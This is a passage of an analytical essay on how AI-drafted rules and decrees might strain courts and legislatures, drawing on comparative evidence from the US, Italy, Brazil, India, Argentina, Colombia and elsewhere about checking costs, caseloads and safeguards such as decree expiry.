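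How much AI drafting speeds up rulemaking depends on how long checking takes, as an invented example shows. An office has 1,000 staff hours a month, and each rule takes 300 hours to write and 100 to check, so it completes two and a half rules a month. If a model did all the writing and checking still took 100 hours, the office could complete ten. But people who didn't write a text have to trace every claim in it. If that raised checking to 300 hours, the office would complete only about three, or two and a half if it had also lost a quarter of its staff. Skerry thinks that verifying a machine-made record would probably take longer than having experts compile it, in which case AI would slow the office down.

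The Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees by January 2026, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to check Gemini's drafts just as it planned to produce more.

Ascher's limit constrains an agency only if it wants its rules to be right or fears losing in court. An agency that accepts "good enough" can publish without checking, leaving opponents to find the mistakes and judges to rule on them. This is the most direct way AI drafting could strain the courts, and it depends more on how careful the agency is than on how fast the model writes.

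Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, worries that officials who let AI draft rules may think less about them, a problem that checking the drafts might not fix. "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," she says, in a remark that Ascher quotes. An official who has to explain why a pipeline needs a certain type of valve may discover halfway through that the evidence points to a different one, but is less likely to notice this when reading a fluent explanation of the first choice.

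The point is good but limited, because the people who decide on a rule have rarely written it themselves. Ascher concedes that senior officials have always had to delegate to fallible subordinates. A model can also help with the thinking if someone asks it for the best case against a proposal. Dooling herself thinks agencies should try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism. The risk is greater with a system like SweetREX, because deletion is the default.

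### Errors and better models

Many objections to AI drafting concern mistakes, and much of the evidence for them is old. In 2025 DOGE used an AI tool to find contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and it valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth $35,000. According to the Revolving Door Project, the tool relied on models that were outdated even then. Skerry, writing in May 2026, compared AI to the predictive text on a phone and said it had a weak grasp of law. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than that, and can work through long records and check that the cases they cite exist. Ascher found that even an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generally declined to make plainly wrong legal arguments when he told it to be candid.

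AI drafts still need checking even when they contain fewer mistakes. Reviewers will read carefully if they keep finding invented cases, but they may stop looking for mistakes after finding none in fifty drafts. The most serious mistakes in a rule are often omissions, such as a study or comment the text never mentions, and these are hard to find by reading the text.

Better models also won't correct a biased instruction. If DOGE asks for reasons to delete housing rules, a more capable model will find more persuasive ones. The decision could still be poor even if every reason is accurate, because nobody asked for the reasons to keep the rules.

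The mistakes in AI-drafted rules are reassuring in one respect for the balance of power, because courts can annul a rule for errors of reasoning. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, an article from February 2026, Ascher therefore advised opponents of the Transportation Department's plan to search its new rules for such errors. That advice was sensible at the time, but it will work less well as the drafts improve.

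## Whether courts and legislatures can use AI to keep pace

Judges and legislators, like outside opponents, can use language models to search AI-drafted rules for mistakes. Several writers think the other branches should use AI to keep up with a faster executive. In the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*, Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy warns that power will shift further towards governments within a few years unless parliaments and courts get similar technology. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that AI strengthens whoever uses it. They are happy for independent judges to choose their own tools, but worry about one large company's product spreading throughout the judiciary. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that keeping the constitutional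 balance may require deliberately speeding up AI for Congress and especially for the courts.

All of them assume that a better-equipped legislature or court would restrain a president more. Some evidence from long before AI bears on whether this is true of Congress.

### What legislative capacity is worth

Legislative capacity is the staff, expertise, money and time a legislature has to scrutinise the executive and write law. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, tested its effect by counting the non-ceremonial executive orders that US presidents issued each year from 1905 to 2013. They compared years when the president's party controlled both chambers with years of divided government, when the other party held at least one. They also allowed for wars, inflation, the size of the government and differences between presidents.

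Before the mid-1940s, Congress had few staff and often borrowed experts from the agencies it was supposed to supervise. During that period, presidents issued 55 percent more orders a year under divided government than under unified government. From 1945, when Congress had started to hire many more people, presidents issued about 10 percent fewer under divided government.

Bolton and Thrower explain the reversal by the kind of laws Congress could write. A well-staffed Congress can give a president it distrusts detailed statutes that leave little room for orders, and can check what he does with them. A poorly staffed Congress has to pass vague statutes. On this account, capacity limits a president mostly before he issues an order. AI could help Congress write tighter statutes, since a model can draft detailed text and search it for loopholes. But the gain would come slowly, because presidents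 can keep using the vague statutes already in force.

In a second test, they dropped the dividing line at 1945 and used the number of committee staff instead. According to their estimates, divided government multiplies the expected number of orders by

$$e^{\,1.68 - 0.24 \ln S}$$

where $S$ is the number of committee staff in both chambers. With 300 staff, about the number in 1914, this gives 36 percent more orders than under a friendly Congress. The effect disappears at around 1,100 staff, and with 2,000 there are 13 percent fewer orders. Each doubling of the staff lowers the multiplier by about 15 percent. If AI made every committee employee twice as productive, and this worked as well as hiring twice as many, an opposed president might therefore issue roughly 15 percent fewer orders. That would be worth having, but it's a small change compared with what AI might do to the number of orders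 a government can draft.

The evidence has weaknesses. Only six of the forty years before 1945 had divided government, although Bolton and Thrower got similar results when they measured how far apart the president's and Congress's views were. Staff figures are missing for most years before 1970, so Bolton and Thrower estimated them by linear interpolation. Other things also changed in the 1940s, including the passage of the Administrative Procedure Act, which they count as part of the growth in capacity even though extra staff would not have supplied it. According to the Hoover Institution, their later book also examines thousands of orders by state governors and finds that capacity affects governors' power.

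The number of orders is also a poor measure of how bold they are. According to an interview from the University of Virginia's Karsh Institute, many presidents since the late 1960s acted most aggressively under divided government, even though Bolton and Thrower find fewer orders in those years. The interview contrasts them with Trump, who signed his most provocative orders while his party held both chambers, when extra legislative capacity would have been of little use.

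### Staff, judges and caseloads

The House of Representatives had 9,247 staff in 2023, only 5 percent more than in 1977, according to Petersen's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (2023). Committee staff, who do much of the oversight, fell from 1,891 to 1,170. Most of the fall came in 1995, when a new Republican majority cut committee staff by about a third. The Senate had 5,717 staff in total in 2020, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Staff levels in the US Congress*.

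Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, which uses data his company sells, reports that House staffing began to decline again in 2025. Members' offices have cut junior permanent jobs and taken on interns, more than 5,750 of them in 2025. Interns usually leave after a few months. An office that gave them good AI tools could produce a lot of text but might have few people experienced enough to notice its flaws.

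The federal trial courts have 673 judgeships, of which 25 were vacant in August 2026 (Ballotpedia, 2026). They received 359,059 civil cases in the year to June 2026, or about 530 for each judgeship (U.S. Courts, *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*, 2026), up from 303,563 in the year to September 2025 (U.S. Courts). Immigration suits probably account for much of the increase. TRAC's *Surge in Immigration Lawsuits Hits Record High in 2026* (2026) counts a record 41,887 immigration suits in the year to March, including 9,911 in March alone, and detention petitions made up a large part of the growth.

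On 31 March 2026, the federal trial courts already had 9,593 motions pending for more than six months and 85,476 civil cases pending for more than three years, according to U.S. Courts' *Report on Civil Cases Pending More Than Three Years* (2026). The federal trial court in Washington, which hears many of the challenges to the administration, had 300 of those motions, but Judge Boasberg, who handled the case about the flights to El Salvador, had none. Judges seem to let ordinary disputes wait so that they can deal with urgent ones.

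The simplest way to add capacity is to hire more judges, but only Congress can create the posts. In 2025 the judiciary asked for 71, noting that filings in the trial courts had grown by 37 percent since the last big expansion in 1990 (U.S. Courts' *The Courts and Congress* (2025)). The Senate had unanimously approved a bill for 66 new trial judges in August 2024. The House didn't pass it until 12 December, when members knew that Trump would choose the first of the new judges. Joe Biden vetoed the bill. AI is attractive partly because judges can start using it even if politicians can't agree on who should appoint new judges.

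### AI in parliaments

Parliaments mostly use AI to handle their own paperwork. All US House staff have had access to a tool called the Comparative Print Suite since 2022. Bills often consist of instructions such as "strike 'may' and insert 'shall'". The tool finds the law each instruction refers to, makes the change and shows the result with the differences marked, which lawyers used to do by hand.

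Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a group of tools called Ulysses to classify bills, send deputies' research requests to the right specialists and sort citizens' comments on bills. The Italian Senate uses software to group amendments with similar wording, so that members can debate and vote on them together. The Italian Chamber of Deputies has introduced a tool that helps members write amendments, which will presumably increase the number they submit.

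Italy also had an extreme case in 2015, when Roberto Calderoli, an opposition senator, used a computer program to produce about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, refused to admit the vast majority of them because examining them would have paralysed the chamber. Sorting software helps with thousands of amendments, but in this case the Senate could keep working because its president had the power to reject them.

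De Vrieze lists similar uses, including transcribing debates and analysing public submissions, but gives no figures for their results. No one seems to have published measurements of whether any of these systems lets a parliament examine more decrees or catch more unlawful ones. They do save staff time, but a parliament could use that time for work other than reviewing decrees.

Schneier and Sanders give two further examples that are less impressive than they sound. One, the first law written entirely by AI, is a city ordinance about stolen water meters, passed in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 2023. A councillor had ChatGPT write it and told his colleagues only after they had voted for it. The other is a model that the French government built to help parliament consider amendments. Its main users were tax officials, who had to sort and summarize thousands of amendments for ministers to respond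 to, so it helped the executive keep up with parliament.

An AI tool for monitoring the executive would scan every order and decree on the day it appeared, list the statutes it affected and flag anything unusual. Such a tool could have helped Argentina's Congress in the 1990s, when about half of President Menem's emergency decrees looked like ordinary ones. It could have identified them within hours, but Congress might still not have acted because Menem's party controlled the Senate.

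Schneier and Sanders also warn that if legislators' offices use AI mainly to turn the party leadership's positions into bills and speeches, legislators will hand their own power to their leaders. In the US House, that would add to the control leaders already showed over the tariff votes.

### AI in the courts

Some judges already consult language models. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, began asking them what ordinary words in legal texts mean, as a kind of second opinion. In 2025 a judge on the District of Columbia's highest court asked ChatGPT whether people commonly know that leaving a dog in a hot car can harm it. Schneier and Sanders think the known cases are only a small part of the total, because judges may not have to disclose that they used a model.

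Brazil's Supreme Court uses AI in a way more relevant to a flood of cases. Its Victor system, in development since 2018, reads incoming appeals and matches them to legal questions that the court is treating together. The court's president at the time said Victor did in five seconds what took staff 44 minutes. If a government issued hundreds of similar orders, a tool like this could help judges find the few test cases that would settle most of them. It wouldn't help where the law prevents judges from grouping cases, as the law mostly did with the detention petitions.

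Two American judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 because of AI errors. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order contained invented quotations and named people unconnected to the case. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, the judges explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity in the first case and an intern had used ChatGPT in the second. Both drafts had gone out without the usual checks.

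Wingate replaced his order with a corrected one, so the state gained little from the mistake. But a president looking for a reason to disregard a ruling could cite an error like this.

Both judges tightened their rules. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft, with printed copies of the cases it cites. This review catches mistakes but uses up some of the time that the model saved. Neals put his existing ban on AI-drafted opinions in writing. The interim guidance sent to all federal courts in July 2025 is looser. Under it, judges and their staff may experiment with AI, but they should verify the results and are cautioned against letting it decide cases. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, instead describe the federal judiciary's guidance as a ban on drafting opinions with AI, similar to Neals's.

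### More people suing without a lawyer

AI also helps people challenge the government. Someone who faces deportation or loses a benefit may not be able to afford a lawyer, and some large law firms have become wary of opposing Trump. A language model can explain the law and draft a complaint. But the courts then have to deal with all the complaints that people file this way.

Shah and Levy studied federal civil cases, leaving out prisoners' petitions and mass litigation. For almost two decades, about 11 percent of cases involved people who represented themselves. The share rose to 14.5 percent in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of cases brought by lawyers did not fall. In a sample of complaints, software detected AI-written text in 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026.

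The average case also produces more docket entries (filings, orders and other events). By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23 entries in their first six months, up from 17 before ChatGPT, while cases with lawyers went from 18 to 22 or 23. Because the number of self-represented cases also grew, their total entries in an average court rose by 158 percent. About the same proportion of these cases still finished within six months, so the extra work had not visibly slowed them down.

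AI might not be the only cause of the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that the Justice Department's civil rights division froze new litigation and lost an estimated 70 percent of its lawyers, which may have left people to sue on their own. That explains at most some of the rise, because the share had already reached 14.5 percent before Trump returned to office. The paper also questions the reliability of the detection software, but the software flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms can't account for much of the increase.

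*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts. Prisoners presumably have little access to chatbots, but a trend that affected everyone should have appeared in both groups. By 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases than in the prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. Zhang and colleagues work for an AI company that publishes tests of legal AI, but their court figures don't depend on those tests.

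Easier drafting hasn't led to more wins in court. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that complaints with signs of AI writing cited more law, but judges dismissed 61 percent of them, compared with 54 percent of the others. Plaintiffs whose complaints showed these signs were also more likely to be suing for the first time. Weak cases that end early still have to be read, though they take less of a judge's time than strong ones.

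Shah and Levy worry that the government will face a queue of lawsuits it can't answer. They write that the largest increases came in areas such as civil rights, immigration and benefits appeals, where the defendant is often a federal agency. This doesn't fit well with the other evidence. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs fell in immigration and Social Security cases, and many civil rights suits are against employers or local police. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm's finding that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49 percent in 2025. So far, AI seems to have added more to the courts' work than to the number of challenges to the president.

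Lawyers on both sides also make mistakes with AI. In May 2026 a lawyer apologized to Judge Susan Illston for invented quotations in a motion in a case about Trump's mass layoffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). He represented a former Homeland Security official who was trying to avoid giving evidence. He had used Anthropic's Claude to write the motion because he was short of time, and he had not noticed the invented quotations.

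### What AI can speed up

AI helps courts and legislatures much more with text than with the parts of their work that require people to respond to one another.

| Task | Likely effect of AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading new orders and comparing them with statutes | Very large | Checking the important ones |
| Drafting resolutions, subpoenas and opinions | Large | Verifying facts and citations |
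| Grouping similar cases or amendments | Large | Deciding that they really are alike |
| Investigating an agency | Large once the documents arrive | Getting the agency to release them |
| Hearing both sides | Small | Each side must see and answer the other's argument |
| Building a majority and voting | Small | Persuading members who disagree |

Suppose a judge spends 40 hours on a challenge to an executive action, 30 of them reading and writing and ten in hearings or making up her mind. If AI cut the 30 hours to ten, including the time to check its work, she could decide twice as many cases. In the earlier backlog calculation, the courts could then keep up with 80 executive actions a month instead of 40. Even if reading and writing took no time, the other ten hours would limit her to four times as many cases as she could decide without AI.

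She might also struggle to save 20 hours on a complex case. Zhang and colleagues report that the best model in an October 2026 test of long legal tasks fully completed only about a quarter. That figure will probably rise quickly. She would still need the ten hours for hearings and thought, because people who lose in court are entitled to have a judge consider their arguments.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could help members of Congress quickly negotiate and draft bipartisan laws. A model might find wording in one night that two committees could accept. But the House's resolution on the Canadian tariffs was short and simple, and its wording did not cause the delay.

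The executive keeps an advantage even when courts and legislatures have the same AI tools. It can act first, and a president willing to skip consultation can turn nearly all the time saved on drafting into faster action. Judges and legislators can't skip arguments and votes. The executive also holds most of the records that courts and legislatures would want their models to analyse.

Giving courts and legislatures the same AI tools as the executive would narrow the gap in expertise more than the gap in speed. Bolton and Thrower assume in their theory that the executive knows more than Congress about how policies will work, and courts long deferred to agencies partly because of this expertise. The Supreme Court limited that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), telling judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the remaining case for deference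 would survive if AI gave judges and members of Congress comparable expertise. For instance, a judge who could test an agency's claims about a chemical would have less reason to accept them on trust.

They also raise the possibility of building checks into the executive's own systems. An agency's AI could automatically comply with court orders, answer congressional subpoenas or send regular updates to a committee. In Minnesota, a system that started a detainee's release as soon as the judge's order arrived would at least have removed disorganization as an excuse. But the executive would have to install these checks on itself. A president could veto a law requiring them, so Congress would probably have to make them a condition of the money agencies need to buy AI.

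## Procedural safeguards that have slowed executives, and how they would handle more volume

Some safeguards can stop or delay a measure without requiring legislators or judges to work faster. The most obvious is automatic expiry. If decrees lapse unless parliament approves them, a government that issues more than parliament can read should lose most of them.

How well a safeguard handles more volume depends heavily on its details. Suppose a parliament can examine ten decrees a month, and the government goes from issuing ten a month to 100. The table shows how many unexamined decrees would be in force a year later.

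| Rule | Ten decrees a month | 100 decrees a month |
|---|---|---|
| Decrees lapse after two months and the government can't reissue them | 0 | 180 |
| Decrees lapse after two months but the government reissues them | 0 | 1,080 |
| Decrees stand unless parliament rejects them | 0 | 1,080 |
| Decrees lapse after two months but parliament approves them in bulk | 0 | 1,080, nearly all permanent |

The number stays steady only under the first rule, because that rule caps the waiting time in Little's law at two months. Under the other three, the number grows by 90 every month. Expiry should therefore keep working at higher volume only if the government can't reissue its decrees and parliament doesn't approve them without reading them.

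### Expiry and reissue

Italian decree-laws lapse after sixty days unless parliament enacts them. By the mid-1990s governments were avoiding this limit by issuing the same text again when a decree was about to lapse, or the day after it did. *L'emergenza infinita* (Simoncini, 2006) counts 34 decree-laws a month just before October 1996, of which only about four were new. The government reissued one decree 22 times.

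The volume of decrees did obstruct parliament here. Each reissued decree came with its own bill to enact it, and hundreds of these bills slowed the timetable. Parliament took longer over each one, so more decrees lapsed and the government had more to reissue. But Simoncini also says parliament largely accepted reissuing. If one chamber amended a decree, the government could put the amendment into the next version without waiting for the other chamber.

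Ordinary judges reacted first, sending the Constitutional Court more than 120 challenges in little over a year. One came from a judge in Macerata who was trying a woman for moving and storing waste without a permit. Since January 1994 the government had used successive decrees to keep a clause in force that exempted some such conduct from punishment. Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 360/1996* (1996) held that a government may not reissue the content of a lapsed decree without new and extraordinary reasons for urgency, and that Parliament's failure to act in time is not such a reason.

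After the ruling, reissue almost stopped, and the monthly total of decrees fell from 34 to 3.3. In August 1999 parliament enacted the last outstanding decree, and for a few weeks Italy had none in force, for the first time in about forty years. But the ruling did not make governments save decrees for emergencies, and they went on issuing new ones at nearly the old rate.

The same case shows how rewording can protect a decree. The three decrees that the judge in Macerata had challenged all lapsed before the Court could rule. In the decree then in force, the Court could review only the exemption clause, which the government had copied word for word, because the overall scheme had changed. A language model could reword every clause each time with almost no effort. Rewording wouldn't make the decrees lawful, since the ban covers decrees that are the same in substance. But judges would have to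 compare the versions, and a new case would have to reach the Court within sixty days.

Brazil's 1988 constitution borrowed the Italian system, with a limit of 30 days, and presidents used the same loophole. *From Logrolling to Logjam*, by Pereira, Power and Rennó, reports that by September 2001 they had issued 619 new decrees and reissued decrees about 5,500 times. Congress then amended the constitution. A decree now lasts 60 days and the president can extend it once. If Congress hasn't voted after 45 days, the decree goes to the top of the agenda and blocks other business.

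The amendment ended the endless reissues, but new decrees rose from about three a month to five, and their share of the measures that presidents sent to Congress rose from 28 to 52 percent. Pereira and colleagues blame the 45-day rule, which let a president decide what Congress would be debating six weeks later and force a quick vote. In 2005 decrees blocked the Senate's agenda in 65 percent of its sessions. The share of decrees that succeeded rose from 43 to 79 percent, but this probably exaggerates the rise because decrees still before Congress count as successes. The link between the amendment and the greater reliance on decrees is only weakly significant once the analysis accounts for the president's popularity and support in Congress. The published version, *Agenda Power, Executive Decree Authority, and the Mixed Results of Reform*, describes the reform's results as mixed.

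Those figures come from years when presidents had broad coalitions, which later presidents often lacked. Congresso em Foco found that Congress enacted 47 percent of the decrees it had finished with under Jair Bolsonaro. Lula got 91 percent of his decrees through in his first term and 84 percent in his second. *Planalto tropeça com MPs* (Souto, 2025) reports that he got 14 percent of 104 through from January 2023 to February 2025. A lapsed decree isn't always a defeat for the government, which can put the text into an ordinary bill or may already have spent the money. Still, Congress can now stop a decree by ignoring it. O Popular's *Congresso entra em recesso sem votar 6x1, taxa das blusinhas* reports that in July 2026 Congress went into recess without starting work on a decree that abolished a tax on online purchases from abroad, because the Senate's president and Lula were at odds.

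If the executive had issued fifty decrees a month instead of five, the 45-day rule would have left Congress with little time for anything else. The lower house softened the rule in 2009 by allowing votes on some kinds of bill before overdue decrees were dealt with. A deadline that only ends the decree, as Italy's does, is safer than one that also blocks the legislature's other business.

A reform that leaves existing decrees in force can lead a president to rush out more before it takes effect. The amendment let existing decrees stand until Congress voted on them, so Fernando Henrique Cardoso signed 72 in the six weeks before the new rules began, and he could have signed several hundred if he'd had a language model to draft them.

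### Why India's ban failed

Indian governments may issue ordinances, their form of decree-law, when the legislature isn't sitting. An ordinance lapses six weeks after the legislature meets again. D. C. Wadhwa, an economics professor, discovered that the state of Bihar had issued 256 ordinances between 1967 and 1981. It had reissued 69 of them several times and kept 11 in force for more than ten years, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The ordinance route is bad, repromulgation worse* (2021).

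Wadhwa sued, and in December 1986 the Supreme Court condemned the practice of reissuing ordinances. But it allowed a government to reissue one if the legislature had been too busy with other matters to consider it. A government could therefore overload the legislature and then cite the overload as its reason for reissuing ordinances, which the Italian ruling forbids.

The Court had remarked that the central government had never reissued an ordinance, but the government later began doing so, for example with one on land acquisition in 2015. According to LiveLaw's *Placing Ordinance before Legislature Mandatory; Re-promulgation Fraud On Constitution* (2017), seven judges called the practice "a fraud on the Constitution" in January 2017 and held that courts can review a government's claim of urgency. The central government again reissued an ordinance two years later. Kerala issued 81 ordinances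 in 2020 and promulgated an ordinance on a digital university five times in about a year.

Italy's ban probably worked better than India's because lower-court judges were refusing to apply reissued decrees that were still in force. The 2017 Indian case concerned ordinances from around 1990, so ministers had little reason to fear a quick defeat. Decrees and ordinances expire automatically, but someone has to enforce a ban on reissuing them, and whoever does can be overloaded.

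Justice Madan Lokur's separate opinion in the 2017 case holds that nothing done under an ordinance survives once it lapses (Supreme Court Observer, 2021). Under that rule, speed would matter less because a government would gain much less from a few months of unapproved law. The majority let some effects survive where undoing them would be impractical or against the public interest.

### Argentina's opposite default

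In 2006, Argentina's Congress passed Law 26.122 on reviewing emergency decrees, more than a decade after the constitution had called for it. Under the law, a decree has no expiry date and stands unless both chambers expressly reject it, according to Universidad Austral's *Informe Ley 26122* (2025).

Argentina's President Javier Milei signed decree 70/2023, which had 366 articles and deregulated much of the economy, ten days after taking office in December 2023. His party held less than a sixth of the seats in either chamber. The Senate rejected the decree by 42 votes to 25 in March 2024, according to El Heraldo's *El Senado rechazó la validez del mega DNU de Milei*, but it stayed in force because the lower house hadn't voted. The opposition tried to hold that vote on 15 October 2026. *Ocho bancas salvaron al DNU 70 en Diputados* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that 121 members attended, eight fewer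 than the 129 needed to open the sitting. Several members from provincial parties had stayed away. The day before, the government had made concessions on a land bill to take pressure off the decree.

Under an expiry rule, the same absences would have ended the decree, because the government would have needed a majority to keep it. Neither Lula nor Milei had a dependable majority, but most of Lula's decrees lapsed, while Milei's most important one has lasted almost three years. This comparison is the best evidence that the default, whether a decree lapses or stands when the legislature doesn't act, matters independently of party control. It's imperfect because Milei's party gained seats in 2025 and he could also bargain with provincial governors.

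Rejecting a decree becomes more disruptive the longer it has been in force. *Las regulaciones que volverían a regir si Diputados rechaza el DNU 70/23* (Chmois, 2026) covers the old rules that would return, including a law on the supply of goods and rules on internet services and foreign trade. Companies have spent three years adapting to the absence of these rules.

Milei issued eleven decrees between 1 December 2025 and 9 February 2026, while Congress was in recess. That equals the number of laws promulgated from the whole 2025 ordinary session, according to Universidad Austral's *En el transcurso del receso legislativo, el Poder Ejecutivo dictó la misma* (2026), but at about five a month it isn't an overwhelming number. If he issued ten times as many, the opposition would have to try to assemble 129 members for each important decree. The committee that is supposed to examine decrees first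 wouldn't help much, since Milei's party secured control of it in September 2026 (Pokorowski, *LLA blindó la Bicameral que analiza los DNU de Milei*, 2026).

Argentina's Congress has tried to stop decrees from remaining in force by default. In 2025 the Senate voted 56 to 8 for a bill under which a decree would lapse unless both chambers approved it within 90 days, according to El Cronista's *Límite a los DNU*. The bill also limited each decree to one subject. That October the lower house passed it by 140 votes to 80 but rejected the key article, which set the deadline, so the bill went back to the Senate. El Cronista's *Triunfo inesperado de LLA* reports that Milei had planned to veto it in any case.

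The reform's single-subject rule would matter a great deal if AI increased the number of decrees. Under it, the government would have had to split decree 70/2023 into dozens of decrees and win two votes on each. Each extra decree would make more work for the government, rather than for the opposition as it does under the present law.

### Ending a measure by vote

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's members demand it, and he cannot veto the demand. At about one in the morning, with soldiers in the building, 190 of the 300 members voted to end it and none voted against. The opposition held a majority, and 18 members of Yoon's own party voted with it. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn.

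The US National Emergencies Act gave Congress a similar power until 1985, when Congress had to give it up because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the Justice Department had suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives voted to overrule the department under a law that allowed either chamber to do so. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and sending it to the president.

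In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate 59 to 41. Under the 1976 rules, which gave the president no veto, those votes would have ended it within a month of its declaration. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two thirds needed to override him.

The Korean procedure could handle ten declarations in a night almost as easily as one, because members could end them all with the same vote. The Reichstag considered a motion of that kind in 1931. But the Korean procedure works best against something as conspicuous as martial law. A legislature might not notice one dangerous order among a hundred dull ones until it had been in force for months. More volume would weaken the American procedure less, since Congress already struggles to end even one emergency against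 a president's wishes. More than 40 emergencies were in force in October 2025, according to Rozenshtein.

### Automatic court review

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviews every emergency decree, even if nobody sues. The government must send each decree to the Court the day after issuing it, and the Court rules on both the declaration of emergency and the decrees. If the Court strikes down a decree, it is void for everyone, so the problem that *Trump v. CASA* created for American plaintiffs doesn't arise.

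The 1991 constitution introduced this system after decades in which presidents governed mostly under a state of siege. Colombia spent about four fifths of the 1980s in some form of emergency and less than a fifth of the following decade. Review doesn't explain the whole drop, because the same constitution also limited how long emergencies could last. But the Court has used its power, unlike Turkey's constitutional court, which declined to review emergency decrees. In July 2023 President Gustavo Petro declared an emergency in La Guajira, a poor, very dry region. Three months later the Court struck it down, reasoning that the region's problems were chronic and that Congress could deal with them by ordinary law.

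A government can avoid automatic review by using a different kind of decree. In March 2020, Colombia's government ordered a national lockdown under its ordinary powers, so the Constitutional Court did not automatically review the order, although the lockdown affected people more than most of the emergency decrees did.

The pandemic also tested the Court's capacity, because its nine judges had to review all of the roughly 115 emergency decrees the government issued in 2020. The Court managed, though many decrees had already served their purpose by the time it ruled. With more than a thousand, it would probably fall years behind, and the decrees would stay in force in the meantime. Colombia's Court must rule even on decrees nobody objects to, whereas American courts can rely on plaintiffs to identify harmful measures. An expiry date would fix part of the problem. If decrees lapsed unless the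 Court approved them within, say, 90 days, a government that sent a thousand would delay its own programme.

### Notice, comment and reasons

American rulemaking combines automatic delays with safeguards that take effort. The comment period and the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect apply to each rule, however many there are. The other safeguards depend on people to read the proposal, object to it, and later sue.

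When people do sue, the procedure can be a strong check. The first Trump administration lost nearly 80 percent of such cases, while earlier administrations typically lost about 30 percent. The difference is very large, even though the higher figure includes measures that agencies withdrew after being sued and opponents naturally chose the weakest measures to challenge.

Agencies can also avoid the procedure legally. The good-cause exception lets them skip public comment where, for example, it would be against the public interest. According to the Government Accountability Office, about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 had no proposal stage, and the exception was one of the main reasons. In a memorandum of 9 April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to repeal rules that conflicted with any of ten Supreme Court decisions, and to use the exception where they could. He argued that keeping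 an unlawful rule in force can't be in the public interest. That argument is circular because it assumes the rule is unlawful, which commenters might dispute.

Leahey counts 287 final rules in July 2026 and 70 that agencies issued without the usual proposal. Most of the 70 were trivial. The 47 temporary rules contained only 14 legal duties in total, but one Department of Homeland Security rule on drones contained 194. He also describes three agencies that skipped the proposal when they changed their environmental review procedures that summer. Each argued that it didn't need a comment period and then, in case a court disagreed, that it had good cause to skip one. Two used nearly identical language. A language model could adapt the same argument to hundreds of repeals.

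In June 2026 the Labor Department published a final rule requiring unions to report their finances in more detail. It did so without a new comment period because it had already held one on the proposal during Trump's first term. The law firm Proskauer (2026) notes that unions had 30 days to comply, although the department estimated that the longest form would take nearly 500 hours. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, sued nine days after publication and asked for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *AFL-CIO Sues Labor Department Over Financial Reporting Rule* (2026). Leahey lists the rule among those that took effect in July by the ordinary route, so his count of shortcuts may miss others like it.

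The department's argument could become important if agencies use AI heavily. Agencies have many abandoned proposals with comments on file. A model could find the useful proposals, update the reasoning and produce a final rule within days. If courts accept the old comments, much of the delay that keeps agencies from issuing rules in large numbers would disappear.

Ten times as many rules would also strain the people who comment. About 700 comment periods closed in July 2026, and no union or trade association could follow 7,000 a month without help. If nobody objects, the agency has nothing to answer, and courts often refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised during the comment period. Opponents could restore some balance by using AI to read the proposals and draft comments, because an agency has to answer every significant comment.

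### Approval in bulk

A legislature that wants to help the government can defeat the purpose of an expiry rule by approving long extensions. Spain's lower house renewed the first pandemic state of alarm six times between March and June 2020, for about two weeks each time. That October it approved a single six-month extension, a period that would have required about a dozen votes at the earlier pace. The Constitutional Court held this extension unlawful a year later, after it had ended.

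In 1996, Italy's Constitutional Court deliberately left room for something similar by holding that parliament could cure an unlawfully reissued decree, either by enacting it or by passing a law that preserved its effects. Seventy-one decree-laws were in force at the time, and Simoncini thinks the Court feared that thousands of provisions would lose effect retroactively. Parliament then passed laws that each enacted the last decree in a chain of reissued decrees and validated all the earlier ones.

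Parliament had refused to go further. That July the government had proposed a law to preserve the effects of every lapsed decree, and parliament objected that it would be approving things it knew nothing about, because there were too many decrees for anyone to work out what they had done. In that instance, volume made bulk approval harder. A language model could now summarize all the decrees in an hour, which might satisfy members who wanted an excuse to vote yes, even if nobody had read the decrees themselves.

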